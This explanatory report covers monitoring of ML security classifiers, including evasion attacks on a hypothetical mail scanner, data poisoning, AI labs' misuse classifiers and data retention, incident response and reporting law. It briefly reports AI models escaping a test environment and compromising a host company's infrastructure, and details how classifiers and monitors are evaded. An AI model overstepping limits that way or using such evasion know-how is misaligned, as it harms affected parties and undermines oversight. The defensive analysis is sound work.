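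The two rows for Blacklight show the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues described. The default settings look very poor partly because stills made up 29% of the harmless images. Flagging every still and nothing else would therefore flag 29% of the harmless images, close to the 31% for small images.

Checking for a pattern in the scores clearly helped, but it takes more queries. The new system needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on small images and 45 on larger ones, while Blacklight usually needs fewer than ten. An attacker who succeeds on the twelfth query would finish before the new system identified the attack.

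The evidence also doesn't yet show that false alerts would be rare in use. In another experiment, the system raised no alerts on 300 harmless sequences of small images. By the rule of thumb for samples with no false alerts, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. If each of the mail service's 100,000 accounts produced one such sequence a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alerts a day.

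### Attacks prepared offline

Stateful detection only covers queries that reach the service. An attacker with a copy of the model can test thousands of variants offline and send only the one that works, which may not resemble any stored query. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Gmail's file-type model, for instance, they could test on the public version.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining their method with training on altered images. In their test, this training reduced the success rate of one offline attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%, an increase that would be unacceptable in most security classifiers.

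The operator may be able to notice an attacker earlier, while they are copying the model. Hooda and colleagues cite a stateful defence against model extraction that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. The defence doesn't help if the model is already public or if the attacker trains a good enough imitation on other data. Zheng and colleagues found that their detector was less effective when attackers did most of their work on a substitute model and used the real one only for final adjustments, though it still caught some of them.

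Stateful detection also assumes that the attacker wants to change one particular input. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any error would expect to find one after about 13 different images. Similarly, a criminal with 50 unrelated malware files can send them all and see whether one gets through. Retrospective rescoring is a better way to find these attacks because it doesn't depend on how the attacker prepared the file.

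### What false alerts do to analysts

Many organisations send their alerts to a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks. Many false alerts can make its analysts slower and less careful, a problem known as alert fatigue. In 2013, criminals installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recount in *99% False Positives* that a new $1.6 million detection system flagged the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alert to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. They suggest the staff there may have been sceptical of the alert.

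Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not. The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

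Most of the alerts that analysts called false were what one analyst called benign triggers, meaning that the rule had worked as intended but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. Alerts about attacks on classifiers will have benign triggers too. For example, a programmer who emails a colleague 40 test versions of a program in one afternoon looks very much like someone probing the scanner.

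Studies disagree about how much of a problem false positives are. Alahmadi and colleagues started from a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that analysts did not consider them a significant problem. The two studies may differ partly because people use the term differently, since an analyst who regards a benign trigger as a correct alert will report fewer false positives. Both studies relied on asking people, whereas Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, worked with a real security operations centre because they thought the field lacked measurements.

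Some experiments suggest that people find rare attacks harder to recognise. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites research in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as the proportion of such emails fell. It also describes a 2012 experiment with simulated alerts. Participants trained on alerts of which 52% were real later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than participants trained on alerts of which 12% were real. Both figures are far above the 1% in the mail service. Adding planted attacks to the queue might keep analysts in practice, and would show how many they miss.

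An analyst can make the right decision about an alert without understanding it. An analyst who dismisses a false alert for the wrong reason may later dismiss a real one for the same reason. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) argues that if analysts can't explain their decisions, they need better decision-support systems.

Software can sort alerts before people see them. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe such a system, developed at the security company Sophos, in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*. They write that alert overload is worse for companies that monitor many customers, because their analysts keep switching between businesses they don't know well. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the criticism that such sorting is an "end of pipe" solution, which deals with bad alerts only after the rules have produced them. It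 also notes that researchers disagree about whether the bigger problem is rules that miss new attacks or rules that fire too often. For the mail service, improving the rule is the better start. Requiring three flags per account instead of one cuts false alerts from about 10,000 a day to 15, without a second system to sort them.

Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that alerts be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. "Anomaly score 0.97" is a poor alert. A much better one would be "Sender 70418, whose account is three days old, sent 100 similar files in two hours. The scanner blocked nearly all of the first 60 and delivered the last 20." An analyst can check each of those facts, and may recognise at once that the sender is a programmer with a new build.

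### Who should receive each alert

An alert should go to someone who can tell an attack from the alert's usual harmless cause. For a jump in scores, that is probably an engineer who would know if a new parser had been deployed that morning. An analyst in the security operations centre would have to ask, and might not know whom to ask.

| Alert | First recipient | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
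| Several flags or many near-duplicates from one account | Security analyst | The account's logins, age and other activity |
| Many scores near the threshold from one account | Security analyst | Whether the files are variants of each other |
| Score shift across the whole service | Model engineer | Recent changes to the model, parser or mail |
| New miss on a planted test | Model engineer on call | Whether the scanner is working at all |
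| Detectors disagree about a file already under suspicion | Malware analyst | What the file does |
| Burst of "not spam" votes | Account-abuse team | Whether the voters are real customers |
| Language model refuses to analyse a file | Malware analyst | Whether the file contains text written for the model |
| Language model fails on many files at once | Model engineer on call | Whether the service is down |

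Engineers need a rule for when to involve the security team, because an innocent explanation may be wrong. If nobody can link a score shift to a known change within, say, four hours, the alert should go to a security analyst. The same applies to a failed planted test, since an engineer might restore the old threshold and close the case without asking who changed it.

An organisation that buys its classifier needs an arrangement with the supplier, because each sees only part of an attack. Alerts have to reach a named person at the organisation as well as the supplier's analysts.

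At a small company, one person may fill all of these roles. That person should probably start with refusals, failed planted tests and repeated flags from one account, which produce few alerts and are fairly easy to check. Score shifts and disagreements can wait for a weekly review.

A detector's accuracy hardly matters if its alerts go to a mailbox that nobody checks. The operator can test the routing by repeating the simulated attack used to test the log, this time without warning the analysts. The tester records who receives the alert, how long it takes to arrive and whether the recipients recognise what is happening.

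## How AI laboratories monitor their misuse classifiers

AI laboratories face many of the same problems as the hypothetical mail service, except that their inputs are people's conversations with an AI model. A misuse classifier scores how likely prompts and replies are to involve a forbidden use, such as planning a cyberattack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have described parts of what happens after a conversation is scored. Much of the detail comes from a 2026 dispute with business customers over how long to keep the conversations.

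### From a score to a ban

OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report to the OECD, lists classifiers alongside other detectors: rules, content review systems, and analysis by people and software.

When a classifier's score is high enough, the laboratory can block the exchange or let it continue and flag it for later review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes both blocking and monitoring. A determined user can learn from a block that the exchange was detected, but a silent flag lets the user have the answer. Blocking therefore makes most sense where a single answer could do great harm, and flagging where the harm builds up over many exchanges.

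Finding the second kind of misuse requires grouping exchanges by account. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) describes an espionage group linked to the Russian state that used AI to research and register web domains, set up servers and send phishing emails. Many honest companies register domains and set up servers, so a classifier that scores each exchange alone could reasonably pass those requests. The group also had a phishing platform that imitated government organisations, and a series of requests that included work on it would look very different from a request for one domain.

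Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the company stores conversations because its classifiers can detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by examining many requests together, a form of stateful detection.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations stored under this policy. Anthropic can let a small group of approved reviewers read a conversation that the automated systems flag, and it records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The company doesn't say how large the group is, what share of flags a person reads, or how soon.

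The laboratory can then act against the account and improve its defences. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company disrupted every operation that the report describes, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. One version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lets the company use flagged conversations to train models for its trust and safety team.

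A classifier trained only on flagged conversations would mostly learn to recognize misuse that some detector already catches, so a laboratory also needs examples from other sources, such as its own tests.

### What the laboratories keep

The customer's contract determines how far back an investigator can look. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers, and the company has separate terms for businesses that use its programming tool, Claude Code, with "zero data retention". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar promise to approved customers who connect their own software to its models.

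| Arrangement | Exchanges with no flag | Flagged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, with scores kept for up to 7 |
| Anthropic's most capable models, for businesses under its June 2026 policy | 30 days | Can be kept longer than 30 days |
| Claude Code with zero data retention | Not kept | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI with zero data retention | Not kept | Not kept |

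(Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties, disputes and fighting violations of its rules. If a consumer agrees to let the company train models on their chats, it may also keep copies without identifying details for up to five years.)

Anthropic keeps exchanges longer if its systems flagged them, so the misuse they missed is deleted first. If Anthropic finished a better classifier on 1 September, the 30-day policy would let it rescore a business customer's unflagged exchanges only back to 2 August. If misuse can take months to recognise, as new malware can, most of the missed exchanges would already have been deleted.

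The seven-year limit on scores has a different weakness. Five years after its systems flagged a conversation, Anthropic could still see the flag but could no longer read the text to check whether the flag was right. A mistaken flag could therefore count against an account long after anyone could correct it.

Some data can also be kept under "zero" retention. In 2024, Anthropic still kept classifier results for customers whose prompts it didn't store. OpenAI limits its promise differently, by reserving the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

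### The privacy objection

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for businesses that wanted its most capable models, including those that previously had zero retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them.

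These customers handle other people's confidential information. A hospital's prompt might contain a patient's records, and the patient has probably never agreed to let an AI company keep a copy. European data protection law limits the storage of such data but doesn't forbid it, so Willing's claim that storing it violates the law is too sweeping. Still, a hospital may have good reason to avoid the legal risk. OpenAI, which was competing for the same customers, made a similar objection, arguing that retention can conflict with companies' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve, according to CDO Magazine.

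Anthropic replied that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers, and the company said such cases were hard to detect without monitoring traffic. This is its best argument, because the monitoring also protects the customer in those cases. Anthropic also said that it never trains models on business data without explicit permission. A law firm, however, may be more worried about a break-in or a court order, and both are possible whenever a copy of its data exists.

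Anthropic changed its retention policy in September after talks with more than 100 business customers. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the new Fable 5.1 model with zero retention. The change is narrower than Willing's title suggests, because Anthropic's policy page, since updated to cover Fable 5.2, still requires 30 days of retention from zero-retention customers unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible.

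The concession also applied only to businesses. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, so neither the June policy nor its partial reversal changed anything for them. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness has as much reason to want privacy as a hospital does, but an individual subscriber can't negotiate for it.

False positives strengthen the objection. Misuse is probably rare, so a large share of even a good classifier's flags may be mistaken. Each mistaken flag on a consumer's conversation can keep harmless private text in storage for up to two years.

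### When the customer holds the evidence

OpenAI previewed its own compromise, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers checked each interaction separately, and the company wanted to find risks that appear only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes how the new system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal. The customer provides the storage. OpenAI says its staff don't have the encryption keys and can't read the content, even after a flag. They learn only the type of activity the system found, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

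Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that nobody at Anthropic reads them and that the customer has to provide staff to review the alerts.

This is probably an improvement for stolen credentials. A bank's security team can compare a flagged session with the employee's logins or call the employee, neither of which Anthropic's reviewers could do. The bank can also send the flags to its SIEM. A small firm with no security staff may gain much less.

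The arrangement works badly if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the organisation responsible. OpenAI's version at least tells the laboratory that something happened. But a security company testing a client's network with permission could also trigger a "possible cyberattack" signal. Without the text, OpenAI would have to ask the customer for an explanation, suspend a customer who may be innocent, or do nothing.

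Local storage may also make it harder to link misuse across customers. Anthropic had argued that it needed to compare activity across accounts as well as sessions. If a criminal uses credentials stolen from five companies, each company may receive a few weak flags and dismiss them, while someone who could see all five sets might recognise a single campaign.

Companies that build products on a laboratory's model can do some of this monitoring themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the laboratories' industry body, suggests that classifiers and monitoring end users may be relevant to such companies too. A laboratory may see a homework app as one business account with a million exchanges a day, while the app's developer can tell which user each exchange came from.

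### Threat reports and missing totals

Laboratories' threat reports are the best public source on the misuse they catch. Anthropic's September 2026 report, its fourth, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and ordinary criminals.

Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, not typical ones. The table of contents reflects that choice, with 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud. Yet in the statement that Willing quotes, Anthropic gives fraud as an example of a "typical" form of abuse. Anyone who used the report to estimate which kinds of misuse are most common could easily rank them in reverse order.

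In some of the cases, the classifiers also missed misuse. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the Russian-linked group had targeted in its planning, reconnaissance and live operations, though some may never have been attacked. If the group used Claude in live operations, the safeguards did not block all of its exchanges in time. The classifiers had at least partly failed, even though the investigators succeeded. The extent of that failure depends on how long the group had been using Claude before Anthropic stopped it.

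Only one of the cases in the threat report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It was a case of illicit distillation, a form of model extraction in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. The absence of other cases has three possible explanations. The extra safeguards on these models may have stopped other misuse. The models were also available for only about a third of the period, because Anthropic launched them less than three months before September, and investigations take time. Finally, people may have misused the models without Anthropic noticing, in which case the misuse couldn't appear in the report.

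Totals would help outsiders choose between them, but the report's overview doesn't give the number of flags or banned accounts, the false-positive rate, or the typical time between a flag and a response. Anthropic's two retention pages don't give these figures either.

A count of banned accounts is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many misusers the laboratory misses. If 10,000 accounts misuse a model and the laboratory catches 10% of them, it bans 1,000. If it bans 2,000 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the laboratory may have become twice as good at finding it.

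The usual way to estimate how much misuse a classifier misses is to check a random sample of the exchanges it passed, but this conflicts with the laboratories' privacy promises. Anthropic lets people read stored conversations only through a controlled process, and the only example it gives of a reason to do so is that a conversation was flagged. OpenAI doesn't store exchanges from its zero-retention customers, so it has none to sample. A laboratory could instead have a stronger model label the sample without anyone reading it, but the estimate would leave out any misuse that both models fail to recognise.

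### The pause on new releases

In November 2026, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause had already delayed some launches.

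An inadequate classifier could delay a model's general release. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Fable generally and restricts Mythos to organisations it has vetted. If the safeguards weren't good enough, Anthropic could still give the model to vetted organisations, but it would have no version it considered safe for everyone else.

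A classifier that was good enough for one model can also be inadequate for the next without getting any worse. Suppose that its score s is the true probability that an exchange is misuse. Let m be the average harm from allowing misuse and b the cost of blocking a harmless exchange. Allowing the exchange has an expected cost of s·m, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − s)·b. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

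s > b / (m + b)

If allowing misuse does 100 times as much harm as blocking a harmless exchange, the laboratory should block exchanges that score above about 1%. If a more capable model makes misuse ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Suppose 0.5% of harmless exchanges score between those two thresholds. The laboratory would then wrongly block 5,000 more of every million harmless exchanges, many of them probably from biologists and security engineers doing their jobs. To avoid this, it would have to accept more harm from misuse or take the time to build a classifier that gives those exchanges lower scores.

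The passage CyberScoop quotes doesn't specify the standard, or whether the classifiers were missing too much misuse or blocking too much legitimate work. Unless Anthropic publishes a figure, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a later release reflects better classifiers or a lower standard. Outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to the classifiers and their records, these evaluators may be able to tell.

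## Responding to an attack and reporting it

Anthropic could hold back new models while it improved its misuse classifiers, but a mail service has to keep delivering mail while it repairs its scanner. Suppose a customer of the hypothetical mail service reports an infected laptop. The log shows that the scanner gave the attachment that caused the infection a score of 0.74, just below the threshold of 0.80, so the service delivered it.

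### Was it an attack?

The scanner may have missed the file because the malware was new. An analyst opens the stored copy and finds a hidden block of text copied from the invoices of a popular accounting program. The text does nothing when the malware runs, but the file scores 0.96 without it. The analyst then hides the same text in 50 other malicious files that the scanner normally blocks, and 46 of them pass.

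The log also contains evidence of intent. Thirty days earlier, soon after model 41 went live, one account sent a series of similar files whose scores fell from 0.93 to 0.79 as the hidden text grew longer. Drift could explain one missed file, but not a sender who kept adding useless text until a file passed.

Real cases are often less clear. Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that bad behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later adjustments and inputs, so an investigation may never isolate a single defect. The operator shouldn't wait for proof of intent before acting, because malware that the scanner missed by accident is just as dangerous to the recipient as malware designed to evade it.

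### Saving the evidence and finding other victims

If the service keeps attachments for seven days, it deletes about 417,000 every hour, so someone should stop the deletions at once. Engineers should also copy the model, the parser and their settings before changing anything, because the repair may destroy the only version on which anyone can reproduce the attack.

The next step is to find what Kumar and colleagues call the "blast radius". For ransomware, this means the other machines connected to the infected one. For the scanner, it means other files with the hidden text, the people who opened them, and other products that use model 41.

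The training data needs checking too. If the service uses delivered attachments as examples of harmless files, model 42 will learn that malware with this text is safe. The evasion attack would then also have poisoned the training data, perhaps without the attacker intending it.

### Containing the attack

The operator has several ways to limit the damage before it has a proper repair.

| Option | Use in this case | Cost |
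|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Block scores above 0.70 | 20,000 more harmless attachments blocked a day |
| Fallback rule | Block files with the hidden text | Some genuine invoices blocked, and the attacker can change the text |
| Human review | Hold files that score 0.70 to 0.80 | About 1,670 hours of work a day, at five minutes a file |
| Rollback | Restore model 40 | Loss of what model 41 had learned |
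| Suspension | Turn the model off | Either more malware delivered or 10 million attachments held a day |

If each wrongly blocked attachment wastes $5 in lost time, the stricter threshold costs $100,000 a day. The attacker may also get below 0.70 by adding more text. The fallback rule is a better first step because it is quick to write and affects few other files. Meanwhile, the operator can run the 50 altered files through model 40 to check whether it has the same weakness. At 100 attacks a day, about eight more malicious files would get through during a two-hour test, even if the new rule stopped none.

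Other systems allow less time to respond. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety classifier can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Suspending the system may then be worth the loss of service. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after a poisoning attack, but Kumar and colleagues note that this may not be possible for every system, especially models that run on customers' own devices.

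### Repairing, testing and closing the case

Blocking one piece of text doesn't remove the weakness, since another program's invoices might also work. A better repair is to change the parser to ignore text the recipient can't see. The engineers could also retrain the model on malicious files that contain ordinary business text.

They then need to test the repair on the known attack files, on a week of ordinary mail, and on new variants made by testers who know what has changed. The fallback rule should be off during these tests because it could hide a failed repair. If none of 1,000 new variants gets past the classifier, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of attempts). That estimate doesn't cover methods the testers didn't think of, which a real attacker may try.

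The repaired scanner can first run beside the old one for a day without blocking anything, then take over for 1% of accounts, and then for everyone. Before closing the case, the operator should warn the recipients, confirm that someone has cleaned their computers, and add the attack files to the planted tests.

The final review should cover why nobody noticed the attack for 30 days. The first account's scores had moved gradually towards the threshold, so an alert for that pattern might have caught the attacker on the first day.

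### When the attack is poisoning

If the attacker has poisoned the training data instead, restoring yesterday's model may not help. For example, if hijacked accounts began casting false "not spam" votes 60 days ago and the operator retrains its filter every week, eight or nine versions of the filter may have been trained on the false votes.

| Step | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Remove the suspicious text and rescore the file | Retrain without the suspicious votes and compare results |
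| Preserve | The files and the model | The votes, the datasets and every affected model |
| Find the damage | Look for malicious files that passed | Look for spam that passed and genuine mail that the filter blocked |
| Contain | Add a rule or roll back | Stop retraining, then return to a model from before the attack |
| Repair | Change the parser or model | Remove the votes and retrain |
| Test | Try new variants | Also try the messages that the votes were meant to help or harm |

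The operator stops the weekly retraining first because the next run would learn from another week of false votes. Restoring the version from 60 days ago also leaves the filter without two months of honest votes about new spam, until the operator can retrain it with the false votes removed.

### Searching old decisions again

The repaired scanner protects future mail, but the old one made 300 million decisions during the 30 days. At 100 attacks a day, these include 3,000 attack inputs. Suppose that a corrected model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless file in 100,000. Retrospective rescoring then gives

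3,000 × 0.9 = 2,700 attacks, and

299,997,000 / 100,000 ≈ 3,000 false leads.

About 47% of the leads are real, compared with fewer than 1% of the alerts from the detector described earlier. Most of the improvement comes from the lower false-positive rate, and a lower rate is plausible when the operator is looking for a known trick. Checking all 5,700 leads at five minutes each would take 475 hours, so the operator should start with files that somebody has opened. It can quarantine the unopened files immediately, because wrongly quarantining one of those does less harm.

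With only seven days of stored attachments, the operator can rescore 70 million decisions. It would find 630 of the 700 attacks in that week, along with 700 false leads. The other 23 days contain 2,300 attacks that it can't examine. The operator could estimate their number by assuming that attacks arrived at the same rate throughout, but it still wouldn't know whom to warn.

Keeping all attachments for 30 days would take 30 terabytes, assuming 100 kilobytes each as in the storage calculation. Keeping only their features would take about 3 terabytes, but the features wouldn't help here because they already contain the old parser's error.

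An operator that had kept all files with scores near the threshold would do better, because it would still have the attachment that scored 0.74 and others like it. But if the attacker had pushed the remaining 2,300 files down to scores near zero, a random 1% sample would contain only about 23 of them.

Even with every file available, the corrected model misses 300 attacks. A search for similar hashes may find some of these, but it won't find unrelated malware that uses the same hidden text.

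### Published response plans

Guidance on AI incidents mostly follows the stages that security teams already use. *AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has four: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication (removing the cause) and recovery; and post-incident activity. The IAPP lists six because it counts containment, eradication and recovery separately.

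The guides' AI-specific advice is more useful. The Coalition for Secure AI asks whether a team should return to an earlier model, delete poisoned memory or rebuild the database that a language model searches for information. OASIS Open said in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) that the first version of the coalition's guide, released in November 2025, included playbooks for risks specific to AI. Microsoft recommends keeping established practices such as clear ownership, and warns that standard security monitoring doesn't record shifts in a classifier's confidence. The Japan AI Safety Institute focuses on observing a system while it runs and isolating the part that has gone wrong.

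Neither list has a separate stage for testing the repair. That may be reasonable for ordinary software, where engineers can often find the faulty line and check that the correction works. A classifier may have no faulty line, so testing should get more time and a separate decision about whether the model is ready.

### Questions left from 2020

Kumar and colleagues listed several things that investigators didn't know how to do in 2020, and at least partial answers now exist for some of them. They asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on models, and MITRE ATLAS now provides one. They also noted the lack of response playbooks, which the Coalition for Secure AI has begun to supply.

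They asked which evidence investigators should examine after an attack: the model file, the queries, the training data, the hardware or something else. Bieringer and colleagues and Pustozerova and colleagues have since published detailed lists of what to record. But Pustozerova and colleagues write that nobody knows how long before and after an incident the records need to cover, or how to collect so much information efficiently.

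Identifying the attacker is still difficult. Kumar and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the usual methods, such as studying an attacker's tools and servers, would apply to attacks on models. Bieringer and colleagues still describe identification as an open research question. They also leave severity scores for AI flaws, another gap on the 2020 list, for later.

The hardest question may be how to know that a patched model is safe. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attack made for one model often works on another, a problem called transferability. The repaired model could therefore fail in the same way as the old one. Google tested its new Gmail defence with as many as 512 substitute models, which shows how a company with large resources can check one product but doesn't give a smaller operator a general method.

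### A common form for incidents

An operator that wants to share what happened has to describe it in a way that others can compare with their own cases. Bieringer and colleagues designed a reporting form after interviewing 12 experts in 2024. It has separate records for the vulnerability and the incident, because one weakness can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. A selection of its fields might look like this for the mail service:

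| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 41 |
| Attack | Evasion with hidden text |
| Did the attack target only the model? | No, it also relied on the parser |
| Access | Anyone could send attachments and see which arrived |
| Attacker's intent | Yes, the sender changed the file until it passed |
| Harm | One infected laptop so far |
| Could it affect other systems? | Yes, if their parsers read hidden text |

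The separate vulnerability record is especially useful for security classifiers because an operator can record a weakness that has not yet caused an AI security incident.

To test the form, three of the researchers used it to describe five incidents. The overlap between their answers averaged 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical, and they disagreed most about harm. ChatGPT's answers overlapped less with people's, at about 0.55. Five incidents are too few to establish how well the form works, and the researchers had an advantage over other users because they designed it. Early users also called it bureaucratic. The form doesn't cover systems with several AI models or components, which is a problem for the mail service because many real scanners are built that way.

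Bieringer and colleagues write that ETSI, a European standards organisation, has adopted their form as the basis for a standard. ETSI's publications only partly show this. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets up a directory of places to find incident reports. *Part 2* (2026) defines a general report based on work by the OECD. The report covers harm, severity and whether someone acted intentionally, but has no dedicated field for the attack method or the attacker's access.

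Those details would fit better in Part 3, the planned "Security Container". ETSI's *TC SAI* page lists the first two parts among the committee's standards but not the third. Bieringer and colleagues also describe what could follow "if" ETSI accepts the form. According to a NIST presentation, another planned standard, ISO/IEC 25870, has 36 data elements, and the largest group describes the harm involved.

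#### Reports about agents

Pustozerova and colleagues proposed an extended reporting form for AI agents in September 2026. An ordinary classifier's error may involve one input and one output, but an agent can reach a harmful result through a long series of steps. Their form therefore records what the agent could do and what it did. For an agent that examines quarantined mail, a report would state that the agent had permission to release attachments, whether a person had to approve each release, and which attachments the agent released during the incident.

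Pustozerova and colleagues also consider attacks on the reporting process. Someone might attack a company so that the law forces it to publish confidential details. An attacker who knows which fields a report contains could design an attack that leaves no trace in them. The researchers have no complete solution to either problem.

### Who has to report

Three laws require reports about AI incidents, and all of them focus on serious harm or on the largest models.

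| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, with shorter limits for some cases |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

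(The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, published in November 2026, gives the revenue limit and the 72-hour deadline.)

The EU law, as quoted by ETSI, counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has ten days to report a death and two days to report the disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. An organisation that only uses the system must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

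Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to copy the model first, since engineers can then experiment on the copy.

The practical effect of this duty is still unclear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the duty's starting date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, until at least December 2027. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

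#### Why an evaded filter may not count

If the malicious attachment installs ransomware at a hospital and a patient dies because the hospital has to cancel an operation, the harm is serious enough for Article 73. But an ordinary malware scanner isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so the article doesn't require its provider to report the death. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that, even for a high-risk system, a compromise doesn't trigger the duty to report unless it leads to harm.

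The American laws don't cover the scanner either, because it is far too small. They cover the leading AI laboratories, but the evasion of a misuse classifier doesn't by itself have to be reported. One kind of critical safety incident under SB 53 is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A laboratory whose classifier failed to stop a criminal from writing ordinary ransomware would probably not have to report it under that heading.

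Under another EU route, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

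The hospital would probably still have to report the ransomware under other laws. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. The hospital might report only that an employee opened a malicious attachment. The scanner's failure would then be missing from the AI incident record, even though the hospital had obeyed the law.

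### What to tell other defenders

An operator with no duty to report can still warn others. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes the usual rule in cybersecurity, which is to share a flaw widely if attackers already know about it, but if few people know, to keep it secret until defenders can fix it.

The choice depends heavily on the slowest defenders. Suppose 50 other mail services have the same flaw, each receives 100 attacks a day, and each would take 30 days to find the flaw alone. Together they would receive 150,000 attacks. If the first operator publishes the details, attacks might rise to 1,000 a day at each service until it repairs its scanner. Even if 48 services need only two days and the other two take 30, the total is

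48 × 2 × 1,000 + 2 × 30 × 1,000 = 156,000.

Publishing would therefore do slightly more harm than silence, because of two slow services. A private warning that attackers didn't see would cut the total to 15,600. The operator could publish the details later to help services it didn't know to warn. If attackers already use the trick everywhere, as they do with blurred logos on phishing pages, they would learn little from early publication.

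Researchers can warn a company privately only if it has a way to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among policies that took a position, 80% accepted reports of inputs designed to fool a model and 71% accepted prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. A researcher who found a way past a misuse classifier might therefore have a harder time reporting it than one who fooled a malware scanner.

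Operators may also stay silent because they fear punishment or embarrassment. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest learning from European aviation, where the law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of identifying details and protects people who report mistakes. The mail service could leave the customer's name, the model and its threshold out of a warning and still make it useful, because other defenders mainly need to know that attackers are hiding invoice text in malicious files and how to search their own mail for such files.
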